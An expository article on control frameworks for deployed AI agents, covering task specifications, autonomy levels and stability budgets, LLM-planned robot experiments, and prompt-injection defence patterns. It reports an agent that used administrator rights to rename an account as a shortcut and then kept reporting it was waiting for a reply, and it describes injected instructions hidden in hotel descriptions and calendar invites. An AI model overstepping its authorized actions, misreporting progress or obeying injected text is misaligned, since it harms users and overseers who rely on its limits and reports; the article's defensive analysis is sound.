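# Control frameworks for deployed AI agents and the trade between flexibility and fragility

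## What a control framework for an AI agent must guarantee

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it carry out a task over several steps, by searching databases, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Software developers use agents to find and repair bugs across whole code repositories, and other people use them for research, data analysis and work in a web browser. The difference from a chatbot lies in what a mistake does. When a chatbot invents a file path, the result is a wrong sentence. An agent that invents the same path may run a delete command on it, as Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*. People who deploy agents therefore surround them with limits, checks, recovery procedures and handover rules, and these together make up a control framework. ("AI control" also names a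 line of research which assumes that the model may work against its operators; "control" here has the wider engineering sense, which takes in honest mistakes and broken tools as well.)

### The model, the harness and the loop

On its own, a language model only produces text from text. It keeps nothing between calls and cannot change a file or a bank account. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists the minimum that developers must add: memory to carry state across calls, and tools to act on the environment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies both. Some writers use "harness" only for the code that runs during the task, and "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand, such as the system prompt and tool definitions. In practice, the running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents, so one word can cover both.

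The harness runs a loop. It assembles a prompt from the task and the history so far, sends it to the model, and gets back text that usually contains a proposed tool call. It runs the call, adds the result to the history and starts again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents the phases of one such loop: set-up, building the context, calling the model, routing the model's output, collecting the tool's result, and condensing the history if it has outgrown its limit. The routing phase matters most for control, because the loop continues if the output is a tool call and ends if it is a final delivery. A run in this design therefore stops when the model produces an answer, and no phase tests whether the task is done.

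Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the work between the model and the harness. The model understands language, plans and proposes actions. The harness determines what the model can observe, which actions it can take, where the state of the task is stored, and how errors are detected or repaired. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness determines when execution may stop. Most of a control framework is in the harness because engineers can read and change it, but can only influence what the model will output.

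Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) formalize the loop in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treating the agent as a controller in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At each step the agent receives a partial observation of the world, updates its memory with it, samples a piece of reasoning, and then samples an action that depends on the reasoning and the memory. The agent's memory can therefore stop matching the world without any signal that this has happened, and the same situation can lead to different actions because both the reasoning and the action are sampled.

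### Faults, errors and failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 95 failed runs, applies three long-established terms from dependable computing to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is the deviation in state that it produces, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. If an agent misreads a timetable, the misreading is the fault, the wrong departure time in its memory is the error, and a booking on the wrong flight is the failure. If the agent corrects the error by rereading the timetable before it books, there is no failure.

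Designers can use the distinction between recovered errors and safety failures to judge how serious a problem is. A malformed tool call that the agent corrects on the next turn is a recovered error. An unauthorized disclosure of someone's data is a safety failure regardless of the final answer, because later success does not undo the disclosure.

Checking an agent's memory for errors involves a difficulty that ordinary software mostly lacks. An integrity check can establish that a stored record hasn't changed since it was written, but an agent's memory consists largely of statements, which can be intact and still false. Whether a statement is an error depends on where it came from and what it means.

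### Writing the task down

No one can say whether a run failed without a statement of what it was meant to do. Wang and colleagues write the task specification as

S = (G, I, A, B)

where G is a test on the final state, I is the set of invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), A is the set of authorized actions, and B is the budget of resources. The run itself is a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations: x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, and so on up to the final state x_T.

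For example, an airline agent might move a passenger to a later flight. It would verify the passenger's identity, book the new seat, charge the fare difference, cancel the old seat and email a confirmation. Its specification might read as follows, with an invented airline and figures.

- G, the goal: the passenger holds a confirmed seat on the chosen later flight and none on the old one, has paid the fare difference exactly once, and has a confirmation email.
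- I, the invariants: no charge and no change to the booking before the identity check succeeds. The old seat stays in place until the airline's system confirms the new one. Net charges never exceed the amount the passenger accepted, and nobody else's booking changes.
- A, the authorized actions: read this passenger's booking, search flights, run the identity check, book one seat, charge the card on file, cancel the old seat, email the address on file, reverse a booking or charge that the agent itself made in this case, and pass the case to a member of staff. Waiving a fee or changing the name on a ticket is not on the list, even if the booking system would accept it from the agent's account.
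- B, the budget: 40 tool calls, ten minutes, and a fare difference of at most 300 dollars.

The goal doesn't specify the order of the steps. An agent could cancel the old seat before booking one on the later flight and reach the same final state, but the passenger would have no seat for a minute or two. Only the invariants rule that out. The software also permits more actions than the agent is authorized to take, and many problems with agents start with those unauthorized actions.

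Length alone is a poor guide to how hard such a task is to control. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. They decline to set a number of steps. The airline task has five steps but clearly qualifies, because the cancellation is right only if the preceding booking succeeded.

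### Completing, complying and stopping

We can use the specification to define three separate guarantees. Task completion means that G holds in the final state. Completion within policy also requires that every action belonged to A and that each invariant held wherever it applied. Safe termination lets the agent finish without reaching G, provided it stops in a way the specification permits, such as declining the request or escalating it to a person, and its earlier actions were also within policy. Without that last condition, an agent that charged a stranger's card and then stopped in a permitted way would count as safe.

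An agent can complete its task without meeting any other requirement. Su and colleagues describe an agent told to free up disk space by cleaning logs. It deleted the system's entire log directory, which removed critical records and destabilized the machine. This presumably freed some disk space, but the instruction included no invariant specifying which logs had to be kept.

The guarantees can also conflict. Wang and colleagues measure them separately because stopping can preserve safety and still block completion. An airline agent that passes every caller to staff always terminates safely but moves nobody to a later flight. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, one agent completes 930 within policy, hands over 50 and breaks a rule in 20, while a more cautious agent completes 800, hands over 198 and breaks a rule in 2. The cautious agent avoids 18 violations but makes 148 extra handovers,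 so it is the better choice only if one violation is worse for the airline than about eight handovers. That seems doubtful for a misspelt email, but a charge to the wrong person's card is probably many times worse than eight handovers, which is a reason to treat different invariants differently instead of adding all violations together.

Stopping is not automatically safe either. If the airline agent halts before it books anything, the passenger is where they started, but if it halts between the charge and the cancellation, the passenger has paid and holds two seats. This breaks no invariant, but someone has to know about it. The permitted ways to stop therefore depend on how far the task has got, and a specification that only allows the agent to "escalate if unsure" omits the hard part, which is defining how it may stop at each stage.

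There remains the matter of how strong a guarantee to ask for. Su and colleagues propose to model agents as constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent picks a policy that maximizes expected reward,

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every constraint i.

R is the reward at each step, Cᵢ the cost of type i, dᵢ the allowance for it, and γ a discount on later steps. This formulation limits safety costs separately instead of folding them into the reward, but it limits only their average across runs. If an unverified charge has a cost of 1 and the allowance is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, the constraint permits about one such charge in every hundred runs. "Never charge before verifying" corresponds to an allowance of zero, but Su and colleagues concede that planners of this kind often approximate their constraints without guaranteeing them. An average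 limit suits costs like delay or spending, but where a single breach is unacceptable, the invariant has to hold in every run.

### A run that met none of the guarantees

In one released trajectory, an agent misses all of these guarantees without doing anything that looks very strange at the time. The trajectory comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software firm with working copies of office software and colleagues played by a language model. Wang and colleagues reconstruct the trajectory from its log.

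The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. The agent had logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had not cloned the repository, and the account still had its new name.

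Xu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same episode a little differently. They report that the agent could not find the right person to ask and renamed "another user" as a shortcut around the hard part of the task, whereas Wang and colleagues specify that it renamed its own logged-in account. Either way, the rename lies outside A, which did not include writes to the user directory.

Wang and colleagues observe that no single step is a familiar model error. The chat system accepted the rename because administrators are allowed to rename accounts, and waiting for an answer is sensible after asking a question. The damage came from the way the steps connected. The fault was the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. This left a wrong name in a shared system and a false entry in the agent's working state recording that Alex had been asked. Two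 later observations provided evidence against that entry, but the agent did not act on them. By the end, G had failed, an action had fallen outside A, and the agent had never used the obvious safe exit of reporting that it could not reach Alex.

The log contains 201 events and 98 agent actions, but only the rename and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A monitor that watched for bursts of activity or malformed calls would have found little. A rule against writes to the user directory would have stopped the rename, but the agent would still have had no answer from Alex, and another part of the framework would have had to handle that.

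Xu and colleagues split each of the benchmark's tasks into checkpoints and give a full completion score of 1 only if the agent passes all of them, with a second score for partial progress. Both scores measure G. If the agent had renamed the account and then found the repository some other way, it could have earned full marks unless a checkpoint inspected the user directory. A safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without any policy violation, would count that run as a failure.

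### Flexibility and fragility

Every specification leaves something out. For example, the specification for a flight-booking agent might not cover a flight selling out while the passenger is deciding, or the airline changing the format of its fare table. Flexibility is the range of tasks, environments and disturbances that an agent can handle without a redesign. Fragility is how sharply its performance or safety falls after a small change in its instructions, inputs or surroundings.

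An agent can be both flexible and fragile. Arunkumar and colleagues recall that early rule-based agents were often robust in the conditions their designers had planned for and brittle outside them. A fixed script for the airline task would complete ordinary changes reliably, but might complete none on the day the fare table gained a column. If it stopped cleanly when it could not parse the table, it would still be safe, even though its completion rate was fragile. A language-model agent would quite possibly read the new table without difficulty, but it might also mistake the taxes column for the fare and charge the wrong amount. That agent is more flexible, but its safety, which the airline should care about most, is more fragile. A claim that a framework makes an agent "robust" therefore needs to specify which of the guarantees survives the disturbance.

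Su and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomy, controllability and robustness form a "trade-off triangle". As agents plan further ahead and act without human intervention, people find their behaviour harder to interpret, verify or override. Efforts to make agents robust against attacks or unfamiliar conditions often add complexity and reduce transparency, which also weakens oversight. Su and colleagues add that static constraints and manual intervention become unsustainable once an agent passes the second of their five levels of autonomy, the level of voice assistants such as Siri. An agent that plans and calls tools in a closed loop, as the airline agent does, is already past that level.

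Su and colleagues base this argument on a review of the literature and do not measure the three quantities. The link between autonomy and controllability is the more convincing one, since an agent that takes forty actions between human checks gives its overseer forty chances to miss something. The link between robustness and controllability seems to depend on where the robustness comes from. Retraining a model to resist hostile inputs may well make it more opaque. But a short program outside the model that blocks any charge before the identity check makes the agent both harder to subvert and easier to inspect, though the agent loses some flexibility in cases where a human clerk would have made an exception. Arunkumar and colleagues report that engineering practice has been moving in roughly this direction, with developers specifying the permitted states and transitions of a task and leaving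 the local decisions to the model.

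## How much the agent may decide while it runs

A developer who leaves local decisions to the model still has to settle which decisions count as local. An airline agent might choose only its next search query. It might also decide which tools to use and in what order, or conclude that the passenger would be better off with a refund than a later flight. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) sorts such authority into five levels and uses control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback, to work out how much stability the system loses at each level. The paper covers agents that steer physical systems such as vehicles and robots, where a stable system is one that returns to its target after a disturbance.

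### Five levels of agency

A controller turns observations into actions. Eslami and Yu describe it by its parameters (for example, how strongly it reacts to an error), its choice of strategy, the workflow that connects its components, and its goal. A designer can fix each of these in advance or leave it open, and an agent's level depends on which of them it can change during operation.

- Level 1, fixed policy: the agent can change none of them. An airline script that always searches, books, charges and cancels in the same order is at Level 1. It stays there even if it contains branches, because the designer wrote the branching rule beforehand.
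- Level 2, adaptation and memory: the agent accumulates context and adjusts its parameters, but keeps the same strategy. Eslami and Yu also put reasoning and document retrieval here. The airline agent might remember that a passenger prefers morning flights and rank the options accordingly.
- Level 3, choice of tools and strategies: the agent selects from alternatives that the designer supplied. A vehicle might switch from a simple feedback controller to one that plans a trajectory when it predicts a large tracking error. The airline agent might decide whether to search first or ask the passenger a question first.
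- Level 4, rearrangement of the workflow: the agent adds, removes or reconnects components. The airline agent might insert a second fare check, or drop one that seems redundant.
- Level 5, revision of goals: the agent can rewrite its objective and generate new designs, within a set of admissible designs. The airline agent might start arranging a refund because no later flight suits the passenger.

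The levels are cumulative. Eslami and Yu place tool use at Level 3, so an ordinary tool-calling agent is at Level 3 or higher, and one that composes its own sequence of calls is at least close to Level 4.

A higher level does not necessarily mean more potential for harm. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated software firm needed no more than Level 3 authority, because it only picked an action that its administrator rights allowed. A Level 5 agent with read-only access couldn't have renamed the account. The level is therefore of little use for judging safety without A, the list of authorized actions in the task specification.

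Eslami and Yu also separate agency from autonomy. Autonomy is the ability to generate actions without outside intervention under a fixed control architecture, and agency is the ability to change that architecture. A thermostat that runs for years untouched is fully autonomous but has no agency, because it can't change its own control architecture. An agent that designs a new workflow for every request but waits for a clerk to approve each step has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

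*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also has five levels, but defines them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. The two scales are easy to confuse, and a deployment needs a level on each. If an airline changes its clerks from approvers to observers, the agent keeps the same authority over its workflow, but fewer people can catch a bad change. An airline that can't afford approvers could instead give the agent less to decide.

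### One margin for adaptation, delay and switching

Control theorists have standard ways to handle a controller that adapts slowly, switches between strategies, or reacts late. Eslami and Yu add an analysis of an agent that does all three at once and generates the changes itself. They find that the changes all use up the same margin.

Suppose that the agent keeps one strategy, holds its parameters constant and reacts immediately. Let V measure how far the system is from its target, with V = 0 on target. A good controller shrinks V at some minimum rate γ per second:

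V(t) ≤ V(0) · e^(−γt)

This decay rate is the whole margin, and each freedom reduces it.

Adaptation slows the decay of V because changing the parameters can increase V while the system is still settling. If the parameters change no faster than a rate ρ, the decay slows by at most Lθρ, where Lθ measures how sensitive V is to the parameters.

Delay reduces the margin because the agent corrects a state that the system has already left. Eslami and Yu add up the latencies of sensing, reasoning, tool calls, switching and replanning. If the largest total delay is D, they assume that it reduces the decay rate by at most βD, where β is the reduction per second of delay. The remaining margin is γ − Lθρ − βD.

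Switching has its cost at particular moments. Each strategy has its own measure of distance from the target, and a state that looks nearly settled by the old strategy's measure may look further away by the new one's. Let ν be the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch. An agent that switches once every T seconds on average makes t/T switches in t seconds, so it can multiply V by as much as ν^(t/T), which is the same as e^((ln ν / T)t). Combining this growth with the slower decay gives

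V(t) ≤ C · V(0) · e^(−(γ − Lθρ − βD − ln ν / T)t)

where the constant C allows for an occasional burst of switches. The bound shrinks to zero only if the bracket in the exponent is positive. This requires γ − Lθρ − βD to be positive to begin with, and it sets a minimum for the average time between switches:

T > ln ν / (γ − Lθρ − βD)

In an invented example, an agent regulates the pressure in a tank and can switch between two control strategies. The decay rate is 0.50 per second. Adaptation reduces this rate by 0.10, and each second of delay reduces it by another 0.05. The jump factor is 1.5, whose natural logarithm is about 0.405. With a delay of 2 seconds, the remaining margin is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the agent must wait at least 0.405 / 0.30 = 1.35 seconds between switches on average. With a delay of 6 seconds, the margin falls to 0.10 and the minimum wait rises to 4.05 seconds.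 At 7 seconds, the minimum doubles to 8.1 seconds. At 8 seconds, the margin is zero and no interval is long enough.

The designer can then recover some margin by stopping the agent from adapting. This brings the margin at 8 seconds of delay back to 0.10, which allows at most one switch every 4.05 seconds. That interval is still shorter than the delay, so the agent could change strategy before seeing any effect of the previous change. The inequality permits this if the assumed reductions in margin are accurate, but a careful designer would probably make the agent wait longer.

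At Levels 4 and 5, two more costs appear. With Ts as the average time between switches of strategy and Tc as the average time between changes of workflow, the full budget is

γ > Lθρ + Ldη + βD + (ln νs) / Ts + (ln νc) / Tc

Here η is the fastest rate at which the agent revises its goals or other continuously changing design variables, and Ld is the sensitivity of V to those revisions. The factors νs and νc are the largest jumps in V after a change of strategy and a change of workflow, respectively.

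The budget explains how an agent can cause instability through choices that each look sensible. Eslami and Yu point out that an agent that always picks the strategy that currently seems best may switch too often while its parameters are still adapting. Their remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for switching one way and the threshold for switching back. Suppose the agent scores its two strategies on one scale, switches to the first when the score reaches +h, and switches to the second when it reaches −h. If the score moves by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. With M = 0.5, a threshold of h = 0.4 guarantees at least 1.6 seconds, which is enough for the tank when the delay is 2 seconds but far too little when it is 6.

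### How far to trust the budget

Eslami and Yu tested the switching formula on a simulated system with two state variables and two strategies, each stable by itself. Without adaptation or delay, the formula predicted a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches. Their text puts the simulated boundary between settling and diverging at about 1.2 seconds, but the caption of their stability map puts it at about 1.35. The lower figure would fit a cautious formula. If the higher figure is right, the system diverged at some intervals that were safe according to the formula, which is possible because Eslami and Yu estimated the constants from the system's equations instead of proving bounds on them. Both figures are close to the prediction, but the system was small and they knew its equations exactly.

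The paper also reports two cases that combine adaptation, delay and switching. In the first, the margin was 0.609, and the reductions were 0.120 for adaptation, 0.075 for delay and 0.197 for switching. This left 0.217, and the system settled. In the second, the reductions were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971, which left −4.662, and the system diverged. These cases are a rather weak test of whether the reductions add up as the inequality assumes, because in the second case the reduction for adaptation alone was more than four times the margin.

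The condition is also sufficient for stability if the assumptions hold, but not necessary. An agent that violates it may still be stable, so a designer who follows the budget strictly will sometimes forbid useful adaptation or switching.

A more serious problem for language models is supplying the constants. In a mechanical controller, an engineer can often bound how fast a parameter changes and how much the system reacts. It's much less clear what the corresponding numbers would be for a model whose behaviour depends on thousands of words of context, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that verifying the bounds may be difficult. They also set the term for ambiguity in language to zero. An agent that hears "table 3" as "table 2" could therefore satisfy the whole budget and move steadily towards the wrong goal.

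In their survey of language models in networked control, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) try to fill that gap by treating a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. The limit holds only with some probability, and they allow that large errors may be more common than a normal distribution would suggest. They call the resulting stability condition a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

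For now, designers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the model out of the fast part of the loop. In the architecture that Du and Chan recommend, a conventional controller acts every few milliseconds, and the language model adjusts its targets or limits at intervals of seconds to minutes. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last settings. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) goes further. Because a system with a model in its loop cannot react faster than the model answers, the paper has the model produce one configuration per request and leaves the rest to a deterministic controller. In Eslami and Yu's simulated system, a delay of about a quarter of a second would use up the entire margin, so a model that takes several seconds to answer couldn't safely run inside that loop.

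Software agents fit the mathematics less well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes them as closed-loop systems. It defines stability as expected progress towards the goal that doesn't decrease, and control lag as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a corrective signal to the model. It attributes both to the harness. But the airline task has no obvious V that decays smoothly, and a wrong charge doesn't go away if the agent waits. The practical lessons probably carry over, though without a numerical guarantee: an agent that gets late feedback should change its approach less often, and a designer who adds a slow tool should reconsider how freely the agent can replan.

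### A robot with eight kinds of action

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), used OpenAI's o3 reasoning model as the planner for two robots. Engineers tightly restricted the robots' actions, and o3 chose which to take and in what order. Mobipick, a wheeled base with one arm, worked among three tables indoors. Valdemar, an agricultural robot, drove between points in a garden and scanned plants.

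The planner could affect its surroundings only through one tool, "act", which accepted eight action types: navigate, move the arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen and speak. Each call contained one action type and a list of parameters in a strict format. Other tools let the planner read a snapshot of the robot's state, check for events and record its reasoning. Conventional software recognized objects, planned grasps and controlled the motors, and after each action it returned a short status message or the cause of a failure. Lima and colleagues consider these messages critical, because the model might otherwise make up a plausible cause for a failure.

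This arrangement made the agent easy to move to another robot. The team adapted the Mobipick system to Valdemar in about one day, mostly by rewriting the prompt's description of the robot and its actions and connecting the same tools to Valdemar's software. That software already offered navigation and docking as callable skills, so the day doesn't include the time spent building it. Even so, the move took much less work than setting up a classical planning system, for which an expert has to write a formal model of the domain.

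Lima and colleagues ran seven experiments, four with Mobipick and three with Valdemar. In the first, Mobipick had to put a multimeter in a box and take the box to another table. Most runs followed a consistent plan, but the robot sometimes placed the box without checking that the table had free space, and sometimes searched for both objects before going back to pick up the first.

The clearest warning came from the second experiment, in which a user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with" when both a screwdriver and a power drill were available. The planner chose the screwdriver because it was lighter, although it was listed in the prompt as harder to grasp. The planned motion would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The planner handled the interruption well. It checked for events, recognized that the arm could no longer move, and waited. When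 the user released the stop, the robot tried the screwdriver again. The user asked for the drill instead, and the robot picked it up.

In another test, the agent planned ahead. It had to carry a loaded box to a table it had not inspected, and a rule barred it from placing objects on unseen surfaces. It couldn't inspect the table while holding the box, because turning the arm would have spilled the contents. So it drove to the table first, inspected it, and then fetched the box.

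A longer task showed the limits of the agent's memory. The robot had to gather every object onto one table, and it set down the box relying on an old observation of that table. An error there could have caused a collision, but the table still had plenty of room. Yet the robot later made an unnecessary trip back to an earlier table to check that nothing remained. A tight cable also triggered the emergency stop during this run, and the robot resumed after a person intervened.

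The Valdemar tests were all in simulation. The robot visited five points without trouble and refused to fly to Paris. It also refused to do a somersault, but the driving patterns it offered instead were equally impossible. In the battery test, it interrupted its round, recharged and resumed where it had left off. The prompt gave no charging target, and the agent picked 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs. The choice is harmless here, but it shows how an incomplete goal gives an agent a little Level 5 authority that no one intended it to have.

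The battery test also revealed a delay unrelated to the model's response time. The agent learned about events only by checking for them between actions, so if the battery fell below its threshold just after a long drive began, the robot could keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. The prompt specified when to check, and the team revised it several times, but the agent still checked irregularly, sometimes repeatedly in quick succession.

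Safety rules in the prompt had the same weakness. The developers repeated important constraints in the robot's description, the operating rules, the worked examples and the reminders of past failures. The agent still occasionally broke some of them during long tasks. Repeating a rule may make violations less likely, but an invariant has to hold in every run, so a program outside the model must check it.

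The closed list of actions did more, and Lima and colleagues credit it with keeping the robot safe when users asked for impossible things. That claim holds for the somersault, which no available skill could produce, but not for the screwdriver, because "pick" was on the list and the agent used it on an object that the list allowed. A closed list rules out every action the designer left off, but it doesn't prevent bad uses of the actions on it. It also helps with the stability budget. Eight action types allow 56 possible changes from one type to another, which engineers could at least begin to test, whereas an agent that writes its own control code has no such finite set.

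All of this evidence is qualitative. Lima and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and give no success rates or measured delays, so the experiments show that these failures occur, but not how often. The study is most persuasive on event checking and broken constraints, because the team tried to correct both through the prompt and did not fully succeed.

### What newer models and later robots have changed

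The planner in the DFKI study is an older model than those available now, and a stronger one might well choose the drill. But even a stronger model could not have interrupted Valdemar's drive, because the harness gave the planner no way to interrupt it. Better models should therefore reduce some of the fragility, but the rest will remain until engineers change the harness.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., October 2026), a survey, reports progress on both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot gripper directly from camera images, without fine-tuning for the task. Across 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, it succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, compared with 19.34% for the best trained robot policy tested. It's remarkable that a general model beat specialized ones, but it still failed more than three times out of four. The result is also weak evidence of how Astra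 would do in o3's place, because the DFKI planner relied on skills that engineers had already made to work.

Choosing the right skill remains difficult. EmbodiedTool, a system from Qin and colleagues, has more than a hundred tools, each with a card that lists its inputs, outputs and conditions of use. Its agents almost always produced valid calls but picked the right tool far less often. The size of each action also affects success. In Show-Harness, another system, halving the length of each movement raised success from 60% to 82% without further training. Smaller movements presumably let the agent correct itself sooner, but they require more decisions, each of which adds waiting time.

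Other harnesses address Valdemar's problem with long actions by monitoring the robot while it moves. In DoReMi, one model writes constraints for the next skill, and a second model checks them against camera images at regular intervals and stops the skill as soon as it detects a violation. HarnessWAM uses a small, fast estimator to track progress and calls the large model only when something relevant changes, which worked better than calling it at fixed intervals. Both reduce the time between an event and the agent's response without making the large model faster. Qin and colleagues caution that a stop request does not guarantee that the robot has stopped, so the agent needs confirmation before it replans.

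Models themselves are also getting faster at simple choices. Some companies now offer decision models, which return a probability for each option in a supplied list and generate no text. Liquid AI's d1 answers text questions in 200 to 300 milliseconds. In a robot, ordinary code would draw up a new closed list of legal actions at every step, the decision model would pick one, and the harness would carry it out only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. The probabilities only compare the listed options, so the best one can score highly even when all of them are bad.

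Other developers have moved away from closed lists. In Code as Policies, the model combines robot functions into programs and writes the missing functions itself. Later systems keep the successful programs in a library and revise them, so the agent helps determine what it can do later. ASPIRE keeps only repairs that pass validation and generalize, and its debugging tools raised success on one group of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. But Qin and colleagues also cite a study of 123 rounds of self-revision in which the accepted changes did not together produce success on the target task, even though each had passed several checks.

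Simulation makes all these systems look better than they would on real hardware. Kuroki and Tang found that success fell from 65.0% to 22.5% when an agent relied on ordinary camera images instead of exact information from the simulator. This drop is a good reason to give little weight to Valdemar's trouble-free tour of the garden. Qin and colleagues still list operation on physical robots and delay among the main open problems.

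### What each level buys, and what it obliges the designer to bound

The table combines Eslami and Yu's stability rules with the problems that appeared in the robot experiments.

| Level | What the authority buys | What the designer has to bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed policy | Predictable behaviour that engineers can test in advance | The conditions in which the policy is valid, and the delay in sensing and computation |
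| 2. Adaptation and memory | Adjustment to a particular user, place or machine | The speed of adaptation, and the age of any observation the agent relies on |
| 3. Choice of tools and strategies | A suitable response when the usual method doesn't fit | The list of tools, the conditions for using each one, and the time between switches |
| 4. Rearrangement of the workflow | Tasks whose steps the designer did not foresee | How often the workflow can change, and which steps the agent cannot remove or reorder |
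| 5. Revision of goals | Vague requests and changing circumstances | The admissible goals, the rate of revision, the criteria for stopping, and the total of all the costs |

The benefits probably diminish for well-understood tasks. Much of the DFKI system's flexibility came from Levels 3 and 4, where the planner picked skills, found objects in unknown places and put its actions in a workable order. Letting it choose a charging target had no benefit, and one line in the prompt would probably have removed most of the variation.

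A designer can also grant authority separately for each decision. The airline agent might choose among search tools and decide when to ask the passenger a question, which is Level 3 authority over actions that are easy to undo. The designer would still require the identity check before any charge, so the agent would have no Level 4 authority over that part of the workflow. If a refund looked better than a later flight, the agent could suggest it, but the passenger would decide.

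Someone also has to track the combined effect of these choices. Eslami and Yu note that when different agents control the speed of adaptation, the delays and the switching rule, no single agent can generally verify the stability condition. Teams of people can have the same problem. One team at the airline might replace a fare tool with a more accurate one that takes five seconds longer, while another team maintains the rule for when the agent changes its search strategy. Each team's work could pass its own tests, and the agent might still start abandoning searches before their results came back.

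## When to fix the plan

A designer can fix the order of an agent's actions before the task starts, or let the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. A fixed plan doesn't change in response to what the agent learns during the task, so nobody can change it by planting text where the agent will read it. Most planning designs give up some of that protection so that the agent can adapt.

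### Four planning arrangements

In a written workflow, engineers program the order of the steps and the model fills in details, such as which flight a passenger means by "the evening one". In a fixed plan, which developers call plan-then-execute, the model writes the list of tool calls using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the harness then carries it out. The model also writes a branching plan in advance, but includes conditions ("if the flight is full, search again") or points at which it may write a new plan. A step-by-step agent has no binding plan and runs the ordinary agent loop, which developers call ReAct.

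| Arrangement | Who controls the order of actions | What can change the order during a run | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written workflow | Engineers | Only the conditions they programmed | Injected instructions, and problems the engineers foresaw |
| Fixed plan | The model, once, before it reads any outside data | Nothing, although an error can stop the run | Injected instructions to use other tools |
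| Branching plan | The model, in advance or at set replanning points | Results that a branch tests, or whatever the planner reads when it replans | Problems the planner foresaw and, with replanning, some it did not |
| Step-by-step agent | The model, after every result | Anything the model reads | Most unexpected results and broken tools, but not reliably hostile text |

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that, besides improving security, a fixed plan is cheaper, because the expensive planning model runs once and smaller models or ordinary code can run the steps. The paper adds that a step-by-step agent can get stuck repeating a tool call that has already failed, whereas a planner that is called again after a failure can reconsider the whole task. The cost argument is simple arithmetic for long tasks, but the failure argument seems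 to depend more on the model, since a step-by-step agent usually has the whole history in its prompt and could reconsider too.

### Prompt injection and six ways to limit it

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives instructions and data in the same form. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a booking assistant that reads hotel descriptions. One description might contain the words "always book this hotel", and another might contain an instruction to copy the user's data into the booking's comments field. They also count hostile text in the user's own request as prompt injection, because a user may be malicious or may paste in text from an attacker's website.

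Developers can train models to resist such text and can filter it out, but some attacks may still succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and propose restricting the agent instead. Once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each of their six design patterns applies this principle and prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

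- Action selector: the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. Text in the results can't influence it. The pattern rules out requests that the developers did not foresee, and any task where the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next action.
- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data. Injected text can't add a call to the list. The pattern rules out tasks in which the choice of tool depends on an earlier result.
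- Map-reduce: a separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. A hostile document can corrupt only its own answer, but the agent can't do tasks that require it to read several documents together.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers as named variables and never sees what they contain. This keeps injected text away from the planner, and it rules out requests like "do whatever this email asks".
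- Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models. The protection is similar, with room for loops and conditions. The pattern rules out tasks whose later steps nobody could write down before seeing the data.
- Context minimization: the harness deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. A customer who slips in a demand for a huge discount can't influence the wording of the final offer. The reply also can't respond to any detail that the query left out.

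### What a fixed plan leaves open

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to John's address. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already specifies both. But the body of the email comes from the calendar, so the attacker can still influence what John reads.

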